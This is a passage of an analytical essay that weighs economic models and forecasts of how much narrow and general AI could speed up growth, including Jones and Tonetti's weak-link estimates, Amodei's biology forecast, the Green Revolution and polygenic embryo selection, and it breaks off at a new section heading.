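Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* contains a striking application: replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19%. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, describes the replaced labour as 50% of economic inputs. The formula with idle inputs gives 19% for that share if σ is 0.2. Jones and Tonetti reach almost the same figure by another route. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, they treat half of that as pay for cognitive work, and they set σ at 0.3. (They print 18%, though their formula gives 19%.)

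Both routes assume that the accountants, lawyers and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be 78% with Jones and Tonetti's inputs and 138% with a 50% share and a σ of 0.2. The truth should lie between these two assumptions, since few accountants could quickly become good electricians. Over twenty years, a gain of 19% would add 0.9 points a year to growth, and a gain of 78% would add 2.9 points, more than doubling the American trend. The 19% is a reasonable figure for the immediate effect but probably too low for the lasting one. An AI that could replace all cognitive labour would not be narrow, so the software rows are a better guide to what a family of narrow tools could do.

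### How easily tasks replace each other

The table shows how much depends on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti's most intuitive evidence is spending on computers. When σ is below one, people buy more of something as it gets cheaper, but their spending on it still falls as a share of income. In American business, the share of income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The fall since 2000 fits a low σ well, but the earlier rise fits less well, perhaps because firms were then finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell.

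The other evidence comes from statistical studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. They treat the estimates as upper limits because the studies also capture firms automating more tasks in response to high wages, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and note that some estimates are below one and others above.

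### Seventy years of American automation

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past growth came from automation. They study American private business from 1950 to 2023, when total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.2% a year. They divide that growth among machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else, such as new products.

A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly do not. A farmer who gave up threshing by hand may have saved little at first, but threshing machines got better every decade.

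To measure this, the two economists needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They used Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. The estimates for private business average 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

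Output per worker, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them. In the model, this adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year, which leaves roughly −0.1% for people's own improvement and all other sources together. Since TFP still grew 1.2%, the difference must have come from better machines. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

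Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those improvements would have become worth less and less, and 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The loss is 50% for software and retail, where the imagined stop comes in 1987, and 20% for the computer industry.

The 87% is much less certain than it looks. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134%, which would mean that productivity fell. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation went half as fast as they imply, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. The estimates are also hard to check, such as the one for how far carmakers had automated windshield installation in 1957. In the January 2026 version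 of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, "essentially all" TFP growth disappeared. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February seminar, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Nearly all the machines in these data were narrow, so the same model gives a rough target for narrow AI. If capital's share of income stays stable, growth in income per person is roughly the improvement from people and other sources plus the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, raising growth from 2.3% to 4.3% would require machines to take over 3.1% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. Growth of 9% would require about 6.4%. Between 1987 and 2017, the software industry automated 3.2% of its remaining tasks each year, and the computer industry 4.2%.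 For narrow AI to nearly double growth, the whole economy would have to automate about as fast as the software industry did, which is demanding but not absurd.

### Simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which improves machines and lets firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

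If AI continues the past pattern, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than at the old rate. If instead all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income would then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. An infinite income means only that the model no longer applies. This fast path begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, well above actual growth that year.

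Whether machines can eventually do every task makes little difference to growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions: that people always keep 3% of tasks, that their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and that machines take over every task. If AI continues past trends, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years.

Their long-run predictions are much more fragile, because they depend on Φ (phi), the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ is above one, each turn of the loop is bigger than the last, and growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. Φ is 2.06 using the computer industry's numbers and 0.95 using those of private business. With population growing 1% a year, 0.95 implies that growth will very slowly approach 19% a year. But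 nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.90, which would imply 9%, or from 0.80, which would imply only 4%.

The simulations have also changed from version to version. Jones presented newer figures in a talk in May 2026.

| Simulated result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra income by 2060 if AI continues the past | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

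January's 19% is unrelated to the 19% gain from replacing cognitive labour. The slow path has barely changed across versions, while the fast one changed by more than three points in two months. The finding that growth would speed up only slightly if automation continued as it has in the past looks fairly solid. The estimate of how fast growth would be if AI broke with the past is close to a guess.

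### Tool World and Agent World

Unlike Jones and Tonetti, Sytsma (2025) separates narrow AI from general AI. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, simulates the years from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI consists of specialised systems that help people but never fully replace them. In "Agent World", AI systems do any job at least as well as people, without supervision, and firms can copy them.

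The model has two main parts, one for producing goods and one for producing ideas. In Tool World, AI makes each worker and each researcher more productive. In Agent World, AI adds workers and researchers, and their number depends on how much computing power the economy buys and how many agents a given amount can run. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

Sytsma ran the model many times with different input values. On average, tools add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and Agent World grows 3.8 points a year faster than Tool World. By 2045, Agent World's economy is about three times as large. The median growth gap is 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with extremely fast growth pull the average up. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy only about twice as large as Tool World's after twenty years.

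Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because Tool World is defined so that growth in the number of people is the bottleneck. As ideas get harder to find, a tool that helps each researcher gives only a temporary boost, whereas firms can keep adding agents. Sytsma's result is therefore a good account of how much the bottleneck would slow growth if it exists, but it isn't evidence that the bottleneck exists.

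Tool World also leaves out much of what narrow machines have done in the past. The combine harvester, for example, replaced people who threshed by hand. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, this kind of replacement produced most productivity growth. The 0.2 points are therefore best read as an estimate for purely assistive tools, and narrow AI that takes over whole tasks could add more.

Agent World has a bottleneck too. Its largest advantages over Tool World, 25 points of growth or more by 2045, appear when AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. The gains are much smaller when agents make up less of the workforce. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

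### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest forecasts, which uses no simulation and hardly depends on weak links. Acemoglu calculates the gain in TFP by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of all costs and makes them 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 2%.

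This shortcut comes from Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result. It holds for small changes in any efficient economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, whatever the value of σ, but it is only approximate for large changes. If software became free, the shortcut would give a gain of 2%, from a 100% saving on 2% of costs. The full formula gives 4.1% when σ is 0.5 and the programmers move to other work.

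As Jones and Tonetti report, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, for a total gain of less than 1%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. If AI makes tasks 20% cheaper, Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI affects less than 5% of the economy's costs, while Aghion and Bunel's implies 35%.

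Korinek and colleagues show how such a gap can arise from disagreements that are each fairly ordinary. They write the gain as a product of four numbers. In their "substantial change" scenario for 2030, labour earns 60% of income, AI affects 30% of labour's tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, and it cuts the cost of that work by about 36% (0.45 in logarithms). The gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. Someone who halved each of the last three numbers would get 0.4%, an eighth as much.

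In that scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030 than without AI. GDP rises more than TFP because automation also leads firms to invest in more machines and computers. Korinek and colleagues consider Aghion and Bunel's forecast comparable in size. They place Acemoglu's slightly below their "modest change" scenario, in which AI makes GDP 1.6% higher.

These scenarios concern general-purpose models. A single narrow tool would add little to growth. A program that halves the cost of a task accounting for 0.1% of the economy's costs raises TFP by 0.05%, so adding one percentage point to growth would take twenty such programs every year. Each would need its own developers, customers and, in fields like medicine, regulatory approval. Christiano's picture of many separate tools adding up to faster growth requires a very large number of them.

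### Would the weak links last?

The case would be weaker if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were higher. At 0.75, replacing cognitive labour more than triples output even if none of the displaced workers find new work. At exactly one, output would become infinite if a single task became free, which is a good reason to think σ is below one. The falling share of income spent on computers also suggests a value well below one.

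But σ may matter less than the pace of automation. Korinek and colleagues keep σ at 0.5 in their "extreme change" scenario, yet growth reaches 15% a year in 2030 because AI by then does almost half of today's cognitive work. They think general-purpose models might do this much, but they don't say how likely that is. The scenario also leaves out rapid advances in robots.

Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak at a conference, makes a similar point about physical work. When the reply appeared in July 2026, the σ under discussion was 0.2, but the blogger says the value stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti list several tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to do the economically necessary ones better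 than people by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, after which energy would limit growth instead. The argument is consistent, but it depends on robots being able to do nearly any job as well as a typical person within a few years. It also doesn't support the case for narrow AI, which could not remove so many different bottlenecks at once.

The reply most favorable to narrow AI is Coey's (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but Coey argues that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when machines take over some tasks in a job, the remaining ones become more valuable, so those profits should grow. For example, a hospital that can read scans almost for free has more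 reason to pay for a tool that speeds up whatever now delays patients.

Radiology illustrates both points. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of their work. Their higher pay should encourage developers to build tools for the rest of it, but so far those tools have not replaced them.

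One reason may be that the remaining tasks are the hardest for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that much of what people do without effort, such as walking and using their hands, is harder to automate than much of what they find difficult, such as chess. If firms automate the easiest tasks first, each further weak link needs a better machine than the last. Jones uses driverless cars as an example of how long one such task can take. More than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American military research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Money alone has often been slow to remove such bottlenecks, though Coey is surely right that it will flow to them.

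Coey also suggests that AI might make research itself more efficient, for instance by finding and combining earlier work, which would make past numbers a poor guide. He further proposes counting AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment, which would turn the model into something like Agent World. Both ideas fit general-purpose AI models better than narrow tools, and Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

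### New goods

All these calculations start from what the economy produces now. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat progress as better ways of doing them, so a tractor with satellite navigation is a new way to till the soil. This works well for farming but less well for antibiotics or air travel, which gave people things they could not have bought before at any price. Software's 2% share of GDP measures what people now pay for software, and is a poor guide to what they might invent if it were free.

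Jones and Tonetti considered this objection. When every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output because it becomes another weak link. They also tried a version in which inventors create new kinds of goods that need new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they left it for future research. Their historical accounts also provide some evidence, because new products fall under "other" growth, which added almost nothing after 1950 beyond what automation contributed. But that result again depends on ChatGPT's dates, and output statistics may miss part of the value of new goods. Still, new goods arrived throughout the 150 years of 2% growth, so narrow AI would have to produce them faster than before to raise growth.

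Some of AI's most important effects would hardly appear in GDP. Jones warns that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, since breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at writing software could help a criminal attack the financial system long before it makes the economy much richer. Conversable Economist argues that the benefits could also go beyond GDP, since AI that sped up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might give people decades more of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any effect on economic growth.

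## The case that biology and medicine speed up first

The best-known forecast of very fast progress against such diseases comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he is more confident about what AI will do in those fields than about what it will do for economic growth or government.

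In Amodei's forecast, biology speeds up only after general AI arrives. The five to ten years begin once "powerful AI" exists, which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He dislikes the term AGI, but this is general AI under almost any definition. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. His argument still matters for narrow AI because some of its steps are about biology itself, and whether they hold doesn't depend on what the AI can do.

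### Amodei's four steps

Amodei begins with the claim that more than half of progress in biology arguably comes from major discoveries made at a rate of roughly one a year. These are usually new ways to measure living things or to change them precisely. Examples include CRISPR, which lets biologists cut DNA at a chosen place, and optogenetics, which lets them switch nerve cells on and off with light.

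He then argues that these discoveries depend more on talent than on resources. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which would be odd if success came from random search. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists found CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Successful projects also tend to be cheap, and often begin as afterthoughts that few people believe in.

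Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes from this that hundreds remain to be made, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

The evidence about talent is weaker than it looks, because it comes from projects that succeeded. Cheap projects that failed are rarely recorded, and a scientist who makes one great discovery gets the money, equipment and students to make another. The long wait for CRISPR is stronger evidence, though some of the delay may have been due to other tools not being ready.

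The arithmetic also has a gap. If major discoveries drive exactly half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make biology advance 5.5 times as fast rather than ten. Amodei closes the gap by saying that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. But the other half might instead limit overall progress. If the two halves combined like tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, biology would advance only 1.8 times as fast.

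### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei also considers weak links, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task. He compares intelligence to pilots, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He sees four things that could limit progress in biology in this way.

- **Time.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people often take years.
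- **Good data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
- **Simplicity.** The chemistry of human metabolism is so tangled that changing one part of it predictably is very hard.
- **Permission.** Drug trials involve regulators and a good deal of bureaucracy. By the European Commission's figures, trials that span several EU countries wait 113 days on average for approval, while China and the United States decide within 60.

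These limits explain why the forecast stops at a tenfold speedup. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because scientists must repeat some experiments a minimum number of times however clever they are. He expects AI to get round some of the limits eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He also points out that medicine has an advantage over many other fields because people generally use new drugs once they exist.

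Some readers found this too cautious, since AI might keep improving far beyond the best scientists. Amodei agrees that it probably will, but expects a smaller effect than people imagine, because by then something other than intelligence would limit progress.

### How much of this could narrow tools do?

Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says repeatedly that he does not mean software for analysing data. He cites AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's program for designing proteins, as proof of principle, but adds that each is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

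The claims that a few discoveries matter most and that researchers can pursue many of them at once do not depend on powerful AI. A narrow system can itself be one of those discoveries, but it cannot supply the talent needed to make them. Biologists had spent decades trying to predict protein structures before AlphaFold, and they could check each prediction against a measured structure. Nobody had set "turn a bacterial immune system into a gene editor" as a problem of that kind. Somebody first had to see that it was possible, and a program built for one task will not identify a different task worth doing.

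Narrow AI can therefore add major tools, but only as fast as people think of and build them. The table starts from Amodei's figure of one major discovery a year.

| Major narrow tools added each year | Speed of biology if major discoveries drive half of progress | Speed if they drive all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| One | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Nine | 5.5 times | 10 times |

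Even one tool of AlphaFold's quality every two years would speed up biology, if each mattered as much as CRISPR. Reaching Amodei's tenfold rate would take nine such tools a year. Each would need its own team, its own well-defined problem and a large set of reliable training data, which few problems in biology have.

General-purpose models are a better candidate for the virtual biologist. Their recent mathematical proofs meet part of Amodei's definition, but they are weak evidence about how much intelligence helps in a laboratory, because a mathematician does not have to wait for cells to grow.

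### Objections from the laboratory

The most detailed reply from a biologist's point of view, McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, appeared a few weeks after the essay. McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, agrees with the essay about what slows biology but puts the remedies in a different order. McCarty argues that many of the bottlenecks are physical rather than computational, so biologists would have to make experiments faster and measurements better before AI of any strength could do its best work.

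One reason is that biologists know too little about cells to predict how they will behave. They cannot reliably predict whether the gut bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to put the gene in and see. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. Cells also have backups. When scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, an important signalling protein, from mice, about 40% died soon after birth while the rest appeared entirely normal, a result no one could have predicted from the gene alone.

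Experiments are also slow and expensive. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. DNA made to order costs about $0.10 per base (one letter of the code), so the 3,000 bases needed for a protein of 1,000 amino acids cost about $300. If a narrow program generates 10,000 designs of that length in an afternoon, the DNA needed to test them all costs about $3 million.

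Experiments can also fail for reasons that are hard to diagnose. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. A chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques argues that to find the cause, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not have been there.

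Amodei answers much of this in his essay. A virtual biologist could choose its experiments better, learn more from each, and run many at once. But running ten times as many experiments in parallel takes roughly ten times as much equipment and material, unless somebody finds a way to use less for each one. The argument that talent matters more than resources comes from a world with few geniuses relative to the number of laboratories. With millions of virtual geniuses, laboratories would be the scarce resource, and McCarty's list of costs would matter much more.

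The two authors differ less about narrow tools. McCarty says that people could remove these bottlenecks without advanced AI, although AI would probably help them do it faster. Laboratories could replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to map every connection in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 billion. Most microbes do not grow in laboratories at all, and Cultivarium, another non-profit, has trained a narrow AI model to address that bottleneck. The model uses a microbe's genome to predict the conditions in which it will grow. It predicts oxygen tolerance correctly 92% of the time and the best temperature 73% of the time.

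The combined effect of such improvements is less clear. McCarty notes that the United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so a slightly faster version of a common method could save millions of hours a year. If it saved each of them one hour in a 40-hour week, the total would be about 25 million hours a year, or 2.5% more research time. This would also be a one-time increase in the pace of research. For biology to keep accelerating, researchers would have to find another such improvement every year, and then larger ones.

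### Cheap sequencing

DNA sequencing has improved far more than that. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked what its sequencing centres spend on reading DNA. Until 2007 the centres used a method that reads DNA in fairly long pieces. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read huge numbers of short pieces at once, and costs began to fall much faster than Moore's law, the rule that computing power doubles every two years.

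The dollar figures below are those that McCarty gives for reading and writing DNA.

| | Around 2000 | Early 2020s | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | $100 million | $700 | About 143,000 times |
| Writing one base of DNA | $20 | $0.10 | 200 times |
| Computing, at the pace of Moore's law for 20 years | | | About 1,000 times |

The cost of reading a genome halved every 14 months on average for twenty years. Biologists can now sequence millions of different organisms, and human genome data have helped them identify thousands of mutations that cause disease. Research that mainly involves reading DNA has accelerated more than anyone expected in 2001.

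Biology as a whole has sped up by far less than 143,000 times. As McCarty puts it, biologists can now read DNA much better than they can understand it. A genome lists a cell's ingredients but gives little idea of when the cell uses them or how they interact, and scientists often do not know what to look for in the data. Writing DNA, which biologists must do to test an idea, has improved far less, and its price has been flat or rising since 2020. The NHGRI figures cover only the one step that became cheap. They leave out assembling the sequence, finding the variants and interpreting them, which is sensible accounting for a sequencing centre.

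Economists who stress weak links would expect this. It does not refute Amodei, who claims that biology needs many more tools, not one tool made vastly cheaper. But it is a reason not to expect too much from a single narrow system, however good, and it suggests that tools have to improve together. Cheap sequencing may still become more valuable, because models such as Cultivarium's learn from the genomes it produces.

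### The Green Revolution

The best candidate for a case of biotechnology speeding up a whole economy is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poorer countries from the mid-1960s. Plant breeders crossed many traditional varieties to produce new ones, including short, stiff-stemmed wheat and rice. These put more of their energy into grain and did not topple over when farmers gave them plenty of fertiliser.

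It is hard to measure how much this raised incomes, because countries that adopted new seeds might have been growing faster for other reasons. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) avoided this problem by using the dates on which international research centres first released improved varieties. Wheat came in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. These dates depended on the state of plant science and the concerns of aid donors, not on any particular country's growth prospects.

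The three economists first compared crops within each country. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in a crop's yield after improved varieties were released with the change for crops in the same country and year that had no improved varieties yet. This largely removes the effects of things like good weather or more tractors, which would tend to raise yields in both groups. Before the release dates, yields in the two groups followed the same trend. Ten years afterwards, the improved crops yielded 9% more than they otherwise would have, and after forty years 75% more.

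Gollin and colleagues then used the mix of crops each country grew in the early 1960s to predict how much the new seeds should have raised its yields. The predicted gain was early and large for a country that grew mostly rice, but late and small for one that relied on cassava. They checked whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer, giving the gains more weight where more people worked on farms. Incomes in countries that grew mainly wheat, rice or maize began to rise faster than elsewhere around 1975.

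By one estimate, if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010. Its population would have been 223 million larger, because higher incomes led families to have fewer children. The lost output up to 2010 would have totaled $83 trillion, or about one year of current world GDP.

If the Green Revolution had never happened, income per person would have been 51% lower. That difference amounts to about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year over 45 years, which is a large acceleration. Gollin and colleagues think the 51% figure is almost certainly too high, since it assumes that nobody else would have bred similar crops and that no other source of growth would have replaced them. They consider a delay more plausible, but their estimate for a delay also has a wide margin of error and leaves out environmental damage and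 effects through world trade. Still, an effect several times smaller would have mattered a great deal, and people ran every part of the process.

Food shortages held back the rest of the economy, because a country that can barely feed itself needs most of its people to farm, however productive its factories are. Better seeds let some farmers leave for more productive work, so national income rose by more than the value of the extra grain. Smaller families accounted for about a fifth of the gain, because more of the population was of working age.

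The episode supports part of Amodei's argument. A few discoveries drove most of the gain, and researchers could work on different crops at the same time. But it fits less well with the claim that talent matters more than resources. Around 1960 India's national rice programme seems to have made no more than a few dozen crosses a year, whereas the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines averaged over 2,500 in its early years. Earlier knowledge mattered too. Improved varieties of rice, wheat and maize came first largely because scientists in rich countries had already worked on these crops for decades, while cassava and millet needed much more basic research.

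The seeds also spread unusually easily. The research centres gave them away, the plants produced more seed, and farmers sold or passed it to their neighbours. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1978 that area had doubled. Some later seeds have spread less easily. McCarty describes a rice that survives two weeks of flooding, while ordinary rice dies after about three days. When it first reached South Asia, many farmers could not get it because others refused to trade with members of certain castes.

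### The size of biotechnology today

Could biotechnology do the same for a rich economy now? The industry itself is tiny. It contributed €38.1 billion to the EU's GDP in 2022, according to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff document on a proposed law. That is roughly 0.24% of the EU's GDP of about €16 trillion.

The European Commission also reports that the industry grew by about 7% a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, it adds less than 0.02 percentage points a year to the EU's growth. To add one percentage point directly, it would have to grow by more than four times its present size in a single year. EuropaBio (2026), the industry's own association, reports slower growth of 4.7% a year, compared with 2.6% for the EU economy. If both rates continued, biotechnology's share of the economy would take 34 years to double to about half a percent.

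These figures depend on what one counts. AseBio (2025), the Spanish industry association, notes that the study behind the €38.1 billion leaves out service providers and companies that have no revenue yet. For the United States, the Council on Competitiveness (2026), a business group, puts the contribution of the "bioeconomy" at $210 billion, a larger share of GDP than in Europe but still under 1%. Highfill and Chambers, in *Developing a National Measure of the Economic Contributions of the Bioeconomy*, a study for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that researchers define the bioeconomy in different ways. Under any reasonable definition, the companies that sell biotechnology are too small to pull up national growth by themselves.

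Biotechnology's effect, however, depends on the size of the activity it improves, not the size of the biotechnology industry. In 1965 the institutes that bred the new wheat and rice were a negligible part of the world economy, but they changed farming, which employed a large share of the people in poor countries. Farming now produces less than 2% of the EU's output, so even halving its costs would raise the EU's overall productivity by less than 1%. Gollin and colleagues argue that the gains from better crops will also shrink in poorer countries as farming becomes a smaller part of their economies, although it still provides about 40% of employment in the average developing country.

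In rich countries, the larger target is health care, which makes up roughly a tenth of GDP. By Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of GDP affected by the cost savings, biotechnology that made health care 20% cheaper would raise productivity by 2%. If that took ten years, annual growth would be about 0.2 percentage points higher during that time and then return to its old rate.

Better health would also let people work longer, a benefit that measures of the industry's size leave out. If working lives lengthened from 40 years to 44, the workforce would eventually be about 10% larger. That is worth several years of ordinary growth, but it would take decades to arrive in full, and medicine would have to add another four years to repeat the gain. Amodei thinks it might, since he considers a doubling of the human lifespan possible. He is less confident that AI can speed up economic growth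 than that it can invent the treatments, because the economy depends much more on what people will agree to do.

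## Could biotechnology speed up progress by raising human ability?

Biotechnology might also speed up discovery indirectly, by making people better at it. This is Vinge's biological route to greater intelligence. If some technique raised people's mental ability, more of them would become good researchers or existing researchers would improve, and discoveries would come faster in every field. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if the world has 10 million scientists, making each 1% better is worth as much as adding 100,000.

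Gains in human ability would only partly translate into faster progress, because many able people never go into research and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so a lasting acceleration would require each generation to be more able than the one before.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the method closest to use. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. Before that last step, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA at the places where people commonly differ. Software then calculates a polygenic score by adding up the variants linked to a trait, each weighted by the strength of its link in large studies of adults. Parents who want a cleverer child would choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

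The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

Here *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The standard deviation of predicted IQ scores among siblings, *s*, equals 15 × *r* / √2, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population and *r* is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. We divide by √2 because siblings share half their genetic variation on average, which leaves half the variance to choose from.

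The best-known figures come from a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, reproduces and extends their work. Shulman and Bostrom started from an estimate that common genetic variants account for half the variance in adult intelligence. That makes *r* about 0.71 and *s* 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Their simulation of 10 million couples gave gains of 4.2 points for the better of two embryos, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand, which is only about twice the gain from ten.

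A gain of 11.5 points would require geneticists to know the exact effect of every common variant. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated the gain from a real polygenic score. Using genetic data from 919 young Greek men, they paired the men at random as if they were couples and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number from one round of IVF.

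Scores have improved considerably since then. By 2026 the best published result for a commercial score came from 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Between siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.36 standard deviations on a reasoning test. The test has only 13 questions, so it measures ability with a lot of error, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 0.45. Comparing siblings is the right check because a score can also reflect differences between families, which don't help distinguish between a couple's embryos. Between unrelated people the uncorrected figure was 0.41, so most of the association remains within families. However, the company has kept its method secret, and nobody outside it can verify the score's accuracy.

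Putting each of these into the formula gives the following gains in IQ points.

| Score used | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score (Shulman and Bostrom) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2019 score (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Best 2026 score, uncorrected | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Best 2026 score, corrected for test error | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the companies, estimates a gain of about 6 points from selecting the best of ten embryos, close to the uncorrected figure. The two sides now disagree more about whether the gain is worth having than about its size.

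### From one child to a country

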